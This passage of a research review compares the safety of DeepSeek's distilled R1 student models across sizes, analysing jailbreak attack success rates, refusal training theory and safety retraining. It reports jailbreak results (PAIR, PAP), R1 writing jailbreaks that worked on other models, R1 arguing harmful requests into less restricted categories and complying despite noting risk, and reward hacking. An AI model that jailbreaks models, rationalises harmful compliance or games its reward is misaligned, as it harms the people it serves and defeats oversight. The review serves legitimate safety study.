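| Prompt injection, attack success | 251 | 25.1% | 39.0% |

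Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation made the model less safe in every test. Five of the six rows support this, though the difference on cyberattack requests is small enough to be due to chance. The jailbreak row contradicts it, because attacks succeeded less often against the student. Results within AIR-Bench also varied by category. The student was 11 points safer than its starting model on hate and toxicity but more than 20 points less safe on security risks.

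Jiang and colleagues made the same comparison, using GPT-4o to choose the safer of two responses, and also found the student less safe. They used Llama-Guard's flags to help select their 350 pairs, so the result describes difficult cases more than typical ones.

Distillation probably made this model less likely to refuse a plain harmful request in English, but it improved the model's results on jailbreaks and Chinese prompts. These findings cannot be extended to the five smaller students, because they had not been trained to refuse before distillation.

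### Jailbreaks

Most of the evidence that larger students are less safe comes from jailbreak tests. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, one automated attack succeeded 33.4% of the time at 1.5B, 43.1% at 7B, 44.7% at 8B, 35.9% at 14B and 55.3% at 32B. They conclude that larger students are more vulnerable.

The full set of results suggests a more limited conclusion, mainly that the 1.5B student is harder to jailbreak than the larger ones. The paper reports 11 series of jailbreak results for the students, but two contain identical numbers under different names, so at least one label must be wrong and only 10 series are distinct. From 1.5B to 7B, the success rate rose in all 10, by an average of 8 points. From 7B to 32B, it rose in eight and fell in two, for an average increase of only 3 points, much of which came from the single attack with the steepest rise.

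Two of the attacks, PAIR and PAP, also appear in *RealSafe-R1*, and the two teams found the same trends for both, although they disagree about plain requests. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PAIR's success rate rose at every step in model size, from 27.8% at 1.5B to 36.7% at 32B. Zhang and colleagues used different prompts and a different scale, and their average harm score for PAIR also rose at every step, from 0.48 to 0.73. Neither team found a trend for PAP. Its success rate stayed between 16% and 21% in Wu and colleagues' tests, and its harm score stayed between 0.58 and 0.63 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

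Results for jailbreaks that do not adapt to the model follow a third pattern. WildJailbreak is a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts modelled on tactics real users have tried. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of safe responses rose from 48.8% at 1.5B to 57.2% at 32B and 67.2% at 70B. Wang and colleagues found 53.2% at 1.5B and 58.4% at 32B. The largest increase is at the 70B student, so its different starting model may explain much of the trend.

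The results from *RealSafe-R1* also show why "robustness" can fall with size even if larger students are no more harmful under attack. The harm added by PAIR, measured as the harm score under attack minus the score on plain requests, was −0.14 at 1.5B, then +0.17, +0.35, +0.42 and +0.48 at 32B. The larger students' scores had more room to rise because they complied less with plain requests. Under PAP, the 1.5B and 32B students had similar harm scores, 0.59 and 0.61, although the attack had made the larger one much worse and the smaller one slightly better.

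### How much of this is chance

A test on a limited number of prompts estimates how a model would respond to similar prompts in general. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Wu and colleagues do not give *n* for their direct requests, but it can be inferred from the five success rates. These equal 110, 131, 133, 133 and 128 successes out of 320, and no smaller number of prompts yields all five. HarmBench's test portion also contains 320 text prompts. At a success rate of 41%, the margin of error is about ±5.4 points for each student and about ±7.5 points for the difference between two students. The largest difference among the five rates is 7.2 points, so chance alone could have produced the whole pattern, including the apparent safety of the 1.5B student.

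The steepest jailbreak result, however, rises 22 points from 1.5B to 32B, nearly three times the margin. The drop of almost 9 points from the 8B student to the 14B one only just exceeds the margin. The 14B rate is also the only one of the five that does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 320, so the 14B run may have covered a different number of prompts.

The harm rates in the China Unicom study are consistent with 463 prompts, 197 on discrimination and 266 on values, and the implied counts of harmful responses for the two subjects add up to the overall count for every student. The 1.5B student gave 33 harmful responses, the 7B and 8B gave 14 each, the 14B gave 6, the 32B gave 4 and the 70B gave 16. The apparent reversal between the 32B and 70B students therefore rests on a difference of 12 responses. If both students had been equally likely to give harmful responses, a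 split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real, but a few errors by the judge would change it considerably. The difference of two responses between the 14B and 32B students supports no conclusion.

The study's accuracy figures are more precise because they come from 1,567 multiple-choice questions. The 14B, 32B and 70B students scored within a point of one another, well inside each score's margin of error of about ±2 points. The 1.5B student's 2.9-point advantage over its instruct counterpart is also within the range of chance, but the Llama 8B student's 7.3-point advantage is outside it.

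Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongREJECT prompts. This is much less informative than sampling one response to each of 300 different prompts, because some prompts are easier to refuse than others. The 1.5B student gave safe responses 24.7% of the time. If its responses had been independent, all five would have been safe on fewer than one prompt in a thousand, but all five were safe on 11.7% of prompts.

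These margins don't account for the judge's mistakes. In the comparison with human labels, Llama-Guard was wrong about 12% of the time and HarmBench's judge about 19%. If a judge makes more mistakes on a small model's confused responses than on a large model's fluent ones, it can create a false trend across sizes that adding prompts would not remove. However, every student in a study faced the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences than comparing their overall rates.

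### When a small model is too weak to do harm

A model produces harmful output only if it is both willing and able to help with a harmful request. Its harm rate is therefore *c* × *u*, where *c* is the share of harmful requests it tries to fulfil and *u* is the share of those attempts that are of any use. Wu and colleagues measured harm rates of about 34% for the 1.5B student and 40% for the 32B student. Those rates would result if the 1.5B student tried to fulfil 69% of requests and succeeded in half of its attempts, while the 32B student tried to fulfil 50% and succeeded in four-fifths. These values of *c* and *u* are invented, but they show that the smaller student could be much more willing to help and still look safer.

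Several results suggest that something like this happens at 1.5B. The clearest is that PAIR, a jailbreak meant to raise the harm score, lowered the 1.5B student's score from 0.62 to 0.48. There is no obvious reason for a disguised request to make a model more cautious than an open one, so it is more likely that the student failed to follow the longer, more complicated prompt.

Researchers can also mistake inability for caution when they read individual responses. Wu and colleagues report that the 8B student answered a disguised request about illicit drugs with fragmented, hesitant steps, while GPT-4 answered coherently. They interpret the student's answer as a partial rejection and a sign of stronger safety constraints. It could just as well be a failed attempt, which Yang and colleagues separated from refusals in their study of compression.

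*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that no jailbreak succeeded against six small models, including the 7B student, on any of 94 questions. Two of the others, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often gave empty responses. The paper attributes these to a safety mechanism, but a software fault would look the same. The 7B student more often gave clear refusals. Direct requests from HarmBench had a 41% attack success rate against it, compared with zero on the 94 questions, which shows how much a single model's result can depend on the prompts.

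Greater ability can also make harmful responses worse without making them more frequent. Zhou and colleagues used two reward models to rate how helpful the 70B student's and Llama 3.3's responses were on AIR-Bench questions that both had answered unsafely. The student's responses scored higher. In the phishing test, the student averaged 1.96 out of 5 for manipulation skills, against 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1, though the exact numbers are doubtful because Llama 3.3 was the grader. If stronger models give more useful harmful answers, a rate that counts every unsafe response equally understates the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

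A small model's lack of skill does not prevent every kind of safety failure. The 1.5B student had the highest harm rate of the six on the Chinese questions, which concerned discrimination and social values. Writing something prejudiced takes no technical skill, and a weak model may even do it more often because it does not detect what is wrong with the question.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the main results, and a higher number always means more harm. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are average scores multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of responses.

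| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, Jiang and colleagues | 80.8 | 63.6 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 49.5 | 44.7 |
| StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues | 81.8 | 63.9 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | – |
| StrongREJECT, Zhang and colleagues | 62 | 44 | 36 | 30 | 25 | – |
| Chinese open questions, China Unicom | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| HarmBench direct requests, Wu and colleagues | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 | – |
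| PAIR, Wu and colleagues | 27.8 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 36.7 | – |
| PAIR, Zhang and colleagues | 48 | 61 | 71 | 72 | 73 | – |

The trend depends more on the type of test than on the research team. Harm falls with size in all three StrongREJECT rows and rises in both PAIR rows, and Zhang and colleagues found both trends in the same five models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the tests measuring different things. Larger students seem better at recognising harm in plain requests. A jailbreak removes most of that advantage by hiding the harm, and larger students then give more harmful answers because they are better able to carry out the request.

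HarmBench's direct requests are the only plain requests on which safety does not improve with size. The most likely reason is the judge, which counts a response as a success only if it does what the prompt asked. A small student that tries to comply but fails is therefore scored as safe. Llama-Guard checks for unsafe content, so it can still flag a failed attempt. This difference does not fully explain the result, because the StrongREJECT score used by Zhang and colleagues is also meant to measure compliance, and it still falls steeply with size. HarmBench's prompts may also be harder for a small model to carry out. Running both judges on the same responses would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

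In the results from *RealSafe-R1*, larger students look less safe when judged by refusal rate but safer when judged by StrongREJECT scores. Refusal rate is the poorer guide because the small student refuses many harmless questions.

The 70B student is the safest on both English tests used by Jiang and colleagues but the second most harmful in Chinese, so its effect on the trend across sizes depends on the language. In both cases, its starting model explains the result better than its size does. *ASCII Attack* (2026) includes the 1.5B, 32B and 70B students in a test of whether larger models refuse more often, but cautions that they come from two base families and cannot isolate the effect of size. The three also started from three different types of model, which makes this problem somewhat worse.

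The 14B and 32B students avoid most of these complications because they have similar starting models and nearly equal ability. On plain requests, the 32B student was less harmful in all five studies, but never by more than the margin of error, and three of the five used the same StrongREJECT prompts. PAIR affected the two about equally. The only large difference was on the steepest attack in Wu and colleagues' tests, whose success rate was 19 points higher against the 32B student, and that comparison depends on the doubtful 14B run. Doubling the number of parameters therefore had little measurable effect on safety in the pair best suited to isolating size.

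## What imitation and reinforcement learning do to refusal in theory

The students' test results estimate *D*, the safety of models trained to imitate one shared text. Whether they are also evidence about *R*, the safety of models trained by reinforcement learning at each size, depends partly on the objective of each kind of training. Both objectives are simple enough that we can work out by hand how they would affect a model that already refuses most harmful requests. In the idealised case their effects are quite different, but DeepSeek's actual recipe departs from that case in several ways.

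### The two objectives

Let *π*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and *T*(*y* | *x*) the teacher's probability of giving the same response. Distillation minimises the cross-entropy

*L* = −E[log *π*(*y* | *x*)]

where E is an average over the training prompts and over responses that the teacher wrote. This is the fine-tuning loss from the first section, averaged over the data. It splits into two parts:

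*L* = *H*(*T*) + KL(*T* ‖ *π*)

*H*(*T*) is the entropy of the teacher's responses, a measure of their variety, which training the student cannot change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

The imitation loss is lowest when the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher does, because the divergence between their distributions is zero only when they are identical. The starting model does not appear in the formula, so it affects only where training begins and how close the student gets to the teacher.

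In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses itself, and training maximises

*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *r* is the reward, *π*₀ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and *β* sets the price of moving away from it. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyse safety using the known solution to this problem:

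*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The best model under this objective is therefore the reference model with its high-reward responses made more likely. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

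Distillation and reinforcement learning also order the two distributions in the KL term differently. Distillation puts the teacher first, which heavily penalises the student for giving little probability to text the teacher often writes. Reinforcement learning puts the trained model first, which penalises it for writing text the reference model rarely would. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of KL penalties, notes that this second form does not penalise a model for dropping valid responses that the reference used to give.

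If the reference model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and the trained model refuses none, with its compliant answers otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. DeepSeek set *β* to 0.001, so abandoning refusal entirely would lower the reward by 0.0023 points, while a correct maths answer adds a whole point. The penalty is therefore too small to do much to preserve refusal, which in theory survives because the model gains no reward by dropping it.

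Distillation is also better than reinforcement learning at teaching a model to do something it never does. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the reason for the case where a student is trained towards a teacher with either form of KL divergence. Under KL(student‖teacher), the push towards a token shrinks in proportion to the student's own probability of writing it, which does not happen under KL(teacher‖student). *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two on news facts that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had not seen, and accuracy reached 38% with KL(teacher‖student) and 11% with KL(student‖teacher). A student that never refuses can thus learn to from a teacher's text, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward a refusal once the model has produced one.

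### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, pursues the reinforcement objective with a group of *G* attempts at each question. It maximises

E[(1/*G*) Σᵢ (min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *βk*ᵢ)]

*A*ᵢ is the advantage defined in the first section, the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *ρ*ᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, which limits how much one attempt can change the model. DeepSeek set *ε* to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so the limit applied only once a successful attempt had become more than 11 times as probable. The last term is an estimate of the KL penalty. With *u*ᵢ = *π*₀(*y*ᵢ | *x*)/*π*(*y*ᵢ |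 *x*),

*k*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − log *u*ᵢ − 1

Averaged over the model's own attempts, *k* equals KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

Because the advantage is relative to the group, the same correct answer affects different models differently. If a weak model succeeds in one of 16 attempts, that success has an advantage of +3.87. If a strong model succeeds in 12 of 16, each success has an advantage of +0.58, so the weak model's success is reinforced nearly seven times as strongly.

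Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.005 yields the same advantages as one whose rewards differ by 1. GRPO therefore only approximates the reweighting formula, and a trivial difference in reward can produce a large update.

### A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts

Suppose a starting model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and a teacher refuses 60%, and that the training sets for imitation and reinforcement learning both include harmful prompts. Both percentages are invented.

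The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so the student's refusal rate falls to the teacher's 60%. A student that started at 30% would rise to 60%.

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a constant reward *c* on these prompts, whatever the model writes. Every response then gets the same weight, exp(*c*/*β*). *Z*(*x*) also equals exp(*c*/*β*), so the two cancel, *π*\* = *π*₀, and the model still refuses 90% of the time. GRPO also leaves the model unchanged, because equal rewards make every advantage zero and the only remaining term, the KL penalty, is already at its minimum.

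The result depends on the reward being exactly constant. If compliant responses earned 0.005 more than refusals, the formula with *β* = 0.001 would multiply the odds of refusal by exp(−5). The odds would fall from 9 to about 0.06, and the refusal rate from 90% to about 6%. A reward difference this small could easily arise by accident. Under DeepSeek's rules, enclosing the reasoning in the required tags carries the same weight as a correct answer, so a model that refuses without reasoning first would lose that part of the reward. Safety RL deliberately gives safe responses a higher reward.

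Cho and colleagues give a more general condition. Let *s* be the safety of a response and *w* = exp(*r*/*β*) its weight. They show that the change in average safety is no larger than

|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*]

with both terms calculated under the reference model. (The algebra in their proof in fact makes this an equality.) If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and average safety does not change. A constant reward is the simplest example.

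They also prove a limit for cases where independence fails, but it is too loose to help here. Under this limit, safety can change by up to the square root of another divergence, *χ*², between the trained and reference models. With a *β* as small as DeepSeek's, the best model puts almost all its probability on correct answers, so *χ*² is about 1/*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of attempts at a problem that the reference model gets right. The limit is therefore at least 100 percentage points for any problem that the reference model solves half the time or less.

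### How well the argument fits DeepSeek's training

The example's least realistic assumption is that harmful prompts are in the training set. Reinforcement learning on maths never samples them, and it calculates its KL penalty only on maths prompts. Two models that solve the same problems in the same way get the same score even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. But a model processes both kinds of prompt with the same parameters, so an update that improves algebra can also change refusal. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) shows a related drift. During its training runs, the divergence measured on responses stayed nearly flat, while the model's probabilities for the prompts themselves kept moving away from their starting values.

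Some measurements suggest that the side effect can be large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts on one safety test and 35.4% on another. After training on maths alone, the first rate fell to 35.1% and the second rose to 39.2%. After training on code alone, the first rate fell to 25.7%. Neither maths nor code training is likely to have included harmful prompts, yet the two versions ended up about nine points apart on the first test.

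Distillation has the same gap in coverage. Maths and code supplied about 92% of the students' training tokens, and the rest may have contained few harmful requests or none, so nothing forced the students towards the teacher's refusal rate. Even where refusals are present, cross-entropy gives them little weight. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a copy that had received a safety instruction. On harmful prompts, the two differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, and the difference faded after about the thirtieth. Cross-entropy counts every token equally, and the average sample in the students' training set was 5,355 tokens long. A student could therefore reproduce nearly all of that text accurately and still get the decision to refuse wrong.

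The reference model is another weak point because DeepSeek did not keep it fixed. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, since a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps and they wanted to leave it room to explore. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps therefore contained 26 of these periods. If training had reached the optimum in each, the reward would have been applied 26 times, which is equivalent to a single run with *β* divided by 26. Replacing the reference also makes accidental drift permanent. If refusal fell from 90% to 64% at one percentage point per period, the penalty would reflect only the latest point, even with harmful prompts in the training set. With a fixed reference, it would reflect the whole fall. DeepSeek used the same schedule when it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement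 learning.

However, the KL penalty may not be the main thing that keeps a reinforcement-trained model close to its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran GRPO without a KL penalty and found that models still moved less than under supervised fine-tuning. They explain that the model trains only on responses it already gives with some probability, so it tends to settle on a nearby way of solving the task, while supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards whatever the supplied text contains. How far a model moves on the new task predicts how much else it forgets, though *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52. Distillation could also use a KL penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning with a KL term, but DeepSeek doesn't list one among the students' settings.

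Staying close to the starting model protects refusal only if the starting model refuses, and five of the six students began as base models. If the invented starting rate is 10% instead of 90%, the comparison reverses. Reinforcement learning with a constant reward leaves the model at 10%, while imitation raises it to 60%. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect distillation to be the less safe method for most of the R1-Distill series. A rare behaviour may also disappear by chance. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that on-policy training can lose an old behaviour once it becomes too rare to appear in a batch. A model that refuses 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of producing no refusals in 16 attempts, and even a reward for refusing can't reinforce refusals that don't occur.

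### What imitation holds fixed

All six students learned from the same long responses, which held constant several things that reinforcement learning at each size would have let vary, including the length of the chain of thought. Under reinforcement learning, length depends on what earns reward, and R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer as it trained. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved without noticeably longer responses or more words such as "wait". The training runs differed in many ways besides size, so this doesn't prove that small models develop shorter reasoning, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce long reasoning. Length could affect a safety score directly when the judge reads the chain of thought, because a longer one has more room for harmful detail.

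Reasoning style is fixed in the same way. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while the "I" used by R1 and the models distilled from it comes from the rewritten cold-start data. Models trained separately from their own attempts might each develop a different style, and some might mix languages as R1-Zero did.

Imitation also removes the effect of exploration, because a distilled student sees a worked solution to every problem in the set, including those it could never have solved alone. Under reinforcement learning, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 30% of the time almost certainly succeeds at least once. Small and large models therefore learn from different problems even when they receive the same list. Kim and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning on other problems,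 their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 17% of the test problems it had previously solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. They suggest that nearly all the updates came from easier problems and that this made the model worse at harder ones.

The solutions a distilled model learns from contain knowledge as well as reasoning habits. Kim and colleagues compared one of DeepSeek's distilled models with one they had distilled themselves, using only problems that its starting model could already sometimes solve. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's could solve a meaningfully wider range of problems. For this reason, they call the comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning "apples-to-oranges". A small distilled model may therefore be more capable than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, and so more able to carry out a harmful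 request.

Finally, a distilled student has no reward to exploit. Under reinforcement learning, a more capable model might find more ways to hack a reward, or find them sooner, so the side effects of training would vary with size. This is a conjecture, because DeepSeek saw such hacking with its helpfulness reward but did not compare sizes. Distilled students can copy bad habits from their training text, but students of all sizes learn from the same text.

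### When the substitution is harmless

If the teacher is the reinforcement-trained version of the student, imitation and reinforcement learning share a target, so *D* should come close to *R*. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on an RL-trained model's responses matched reinforcement learning in both performance on the new task and how much the model forgot. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses from its own RL-trained version, and it scored 74.2% on a maths test, compared with 74.8% for the RL-trained version. Neither result covers refusal, but both suggest that the source of the text matters more than the training algorithm. A distilled series built this way would need a separate teacher for each size, whereas all six R1-Distill models were trained on reasoning text generated by one 671-billion-parameter model.

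With a shared teacher, *D* and *R* may differ at every size and still show the same trend. Let *G*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) be the gap between the methods at size *s*. For a small and a large model,

*R*(large) − *R*(small) = [*D*(large) − *D*(small)] − [*G*(large) − *G*(small)]

The last bracket is a difference of differences. If it is zero, the two trends are identical, no matter how large the gap is. The table gives three examples, with invented refusal rates on harmful prompts.

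| Invented case | *D*, small | *D*, large | *R*, small | *R*, large | Gap, small | Gap, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% | −10 | −10 |
| Changing gap | 50% | 70% | 75% | 65% | −25 | +5 |
| Both methods reach their optimum | 60% | 60% | 50% | 90% | +10 | −30 |

In the first case, distilled models refuse less than reinforcement-trained ones at both sizes but still give the correct estimate of the effect of size. In the second, the distilled models are the same as in the first, but the trend with size in the reinforcement-trained models is reversed. The last row applies the earlier theory to starting models that refuse 50% and 90% of the time and a teacher that refuses 60%. Reinforcement learning preserves the 40-point difference between the starting models, while imitation erases it. On prompts like those in the training text, a shared teacher tends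 to flatten any trend with size in the starting models.

The formula also shows how much the gap would have to change between model sizes to overturn a published result. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average share of safe responses was 32.6 points higher at 32B than at 1.5B, so the gap would have to change by 32.6 points for reinforcement-trained models of those sizes to show no improvement. The rise between 14B and 32B was only 3.9 points, so a much smaller change could reverse it.

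There is some reason to expect the gap between distillation and reasoning RL to change with model size. Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models for safety, either on fixed responses (off-policy) or on responses each model wrote during training (on-policy). On-policy training gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, and its advantage was largest in small models, at 8.85 points for the 1.5B student. This was safety training with a prompted copy of the model as teacher, so it doesn't measure the gap between distillation and reasoning RL, but it shows that the difference between on-policy and off-policy training can depend on size.

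Testing whether the gap *G* is constant requires distilled and reinforcement-trained models at two or more sizes, since one size gives only one value of *G*. It also requires many prompts. With 320 prompts per model and rates near 50%, the difference between the gaps at two sizes has a margin of error of about ±11 points, assuming the four rates are independent.

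## Experiments that compare the two training methods

Training one starting model by both methods directly measures the gap *G* at that size. DeepSeek did this at 32 billion parameters to compare reasoning ability. Most safety experiments instead take a finished reasoning model and vary the safety training that follows. They show that just over a hundred updates can change a student's measured safety more than a twentyfold difference in size does, and that the choice of training text often matters more than whether the training uses imitation or reinforcement learning.

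### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek built its 32B student from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. It also trained the same base model with reasoning RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems, to produce Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME scores of 47.0% for this model and 72.6% for the student. The student also led by 17 points on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, by 7 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and by about 3 on MATH-500, where both scored above 90%. Taking each model's most common answer from 64 attempts raised the AIME scores to 60.0% and 83.3%, but most of the gap remained.

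Both runs started from the same model, but only the distilled model learned from a much larger model's solutions. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient way to train small models, and that reinforcement learning on a small model may not match its results even with enormous computing power.

This difference in ability would complicate any safety comparison between the two models. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero scored slightly below the Llama 8B student on the AIME, so it might look safer than the 32B student on any test that counts only usable answers to harmful requests, even if both models complied equally often.

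The gap in ability between distilled and RL-trained models may also change with size. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for reasoning RL because Alibaba had released it before o1 existed, so its pretraining text could not have included the output of such a model. After about 10,000 updates, the RL-trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruct version. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 55.5%, about two and a half times the RL-trained model's score, whereas at 32B the ratio was about one and a half. The 7B comparison is rough because the distilled model started from a later generation of Qwen.

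In DeepSeek's earliest attempts at small sizes, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7B model or a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Both became repetitive as their responses grew longer. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that specialised pretraining can partly make up for size, but reinforcement-trained counterparts of the smallest distilled models might still be much weaker reasoners.

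DeepSeek compared R1, DeepSeek-V3 and four models from other companies on six public safety benchmarks, and included neither of the 32B models. Outside researchers can test the distilled 32B model themselves, but DeepSeek does not list the reinforcement-trained one, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, among its released models.

### Accuracy and capability

Kim and colleagues separate two kinds of improvement that a single score can hide. Accuracy is the average chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Capability is the average chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which for a problem with success rate *p* is

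1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average accuracy is 26%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises to 45%, but capability halves because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Reinforcement learning had a milder version of this effect on two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The team trained them on 7,500 maths problems and sampled 256 responses to each problem before and after training. The 1.5B model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems it had originally solved in 65 to 128 of the 256 responses, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved in one to four.

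Distillation can also raise capability, but only when the teacher's text adds new knowledge. Without new knowledge, the distilled model improved on the easier problems and got worse at the hardest, much as the reinforcement-trained model had.

Reinforcement learning still improved accuracy more than imitation when the model had only its own responses to learn from. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model on its own correct responses raised its accuracy on new problems from 62.6% to 63.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.8%. Kim and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning led the model to write better responses than any it had produced before.

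They measured no safety outcomes, but the distinction applies to jailbreaks too, because an attacker can keep trying. Fu and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeed and the share of 159 harmful behaviours that at least one attempt elicits. Against one safety-trained version of Qwen3-8B, jailbreak templates written by people succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts but elicited 90.6% of the behaviours at least once. Against a second version, the figures were 0.7% and 61.6%. A distilled model and a reinforcement-trained one could therefore have equally low average attack success rates but differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker.

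### Safety before and after reasoning training

Cho and colleagues conclude that reasoning RL can improve reasoning with no loss of safety, under assumptions they consider plausible. The OLMo 3 measurements by Latif and colleagues, described in the previous section, only partly support this, since training on maths made unsafe answers rarer on one test and more common on another. Those models were also trained from a base model, which had no trained refusals to lose, so the results can't establish whether reasoning RL would preserve the refusals of an instruct model.

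DeepSeek's two large models, R1 and DeepSeek-V3, can also be compared because both come from DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and suggests that reasoning training may be a cause. It also shows that R1 could use its reasoning to write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on safety-trained models from Google and Meta, an ability that a refusal rate would not measure.

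In DeepSeek's own results, R1 and V3 differ in safety mainly on one benchmark, HarmBench. Without the outside filter, V3 scored 67.0% and R1 58.0%, judged on final answers. On the other five benchmarks, V3 averaged 96.4% and R1 96.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to its failure to refuse copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reasoning RL and safety RL in turn, so even a clear difference from V3 would not show which stage caused it.

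*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the 7B student with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, the student scored 0.35 and the instruct model 0.91. This comparison has the same problem as the China Unicom one, because DeepSeek did not build the student from the instruct model.

Their test of Qwen3-8B avoids that problem because the model can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same parameters. It scored 0.90 on the deception questions without reasoning and 0.71 with it. A reasoning model and an instruct model may therefore show a safety gap because only one of them reasons before it answers, even if their training preserved refusal equally well. Comparing a distilled model with a reinforcement-trained one would avoid most of this difficulty if both write chains of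 thought of similar length.

### Retraining the students on 15,000 refusals

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five of the students, from 1.5B to 32B, on responses in which R1 reasons about a harmful request and then refuses it. R1 needed prompting to produce these, because its reasoning often mentioned the risk in a request but its answer complied anyway. When given detailed safety policies, R1 sometimes argued elaborately that a request belonged in a less restricted category. The team therefore chose plainly unacceptable requests, told R1 to refuse whenever it found an obvious risk, and discarded any response without a clear refusal. This left 10,000 responses to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks.

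The retraining was light. One pass through the data in batches of 128 takes about 117 updates, compared with more than 25,000 in DeepSeek's original distillation, and the learning rate was 10 to 20 times lower than DeepSeek's initial rates for the same students. Even so, the average harm score on plain StrongREJECT requests fell to 0.00 at every size. Before retraining, smaller students had scored higher than larger ones. The original scores evidently came more from a lack of refusal examples than from any lasting effect of distillation.

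After retraining, jailbreaks still worked better on the larger models. The harm score under PAIR was 0.02 at 1.5B, 0.11 at 7B, 0.25 at 8B, 0.15 at 14B and 0.27 at 32B. The smallest models scored low largely because they refused almost everything, as their responses to XSTest show. The last two columns of the table give the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Student | Unsafe prompts refused after retraining | Harmless prompts refused after retraining | Difference before | Difference after |
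|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 85.5% | 72.0% | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 98.0% | 88.8% | 27.1 | 9.2 |
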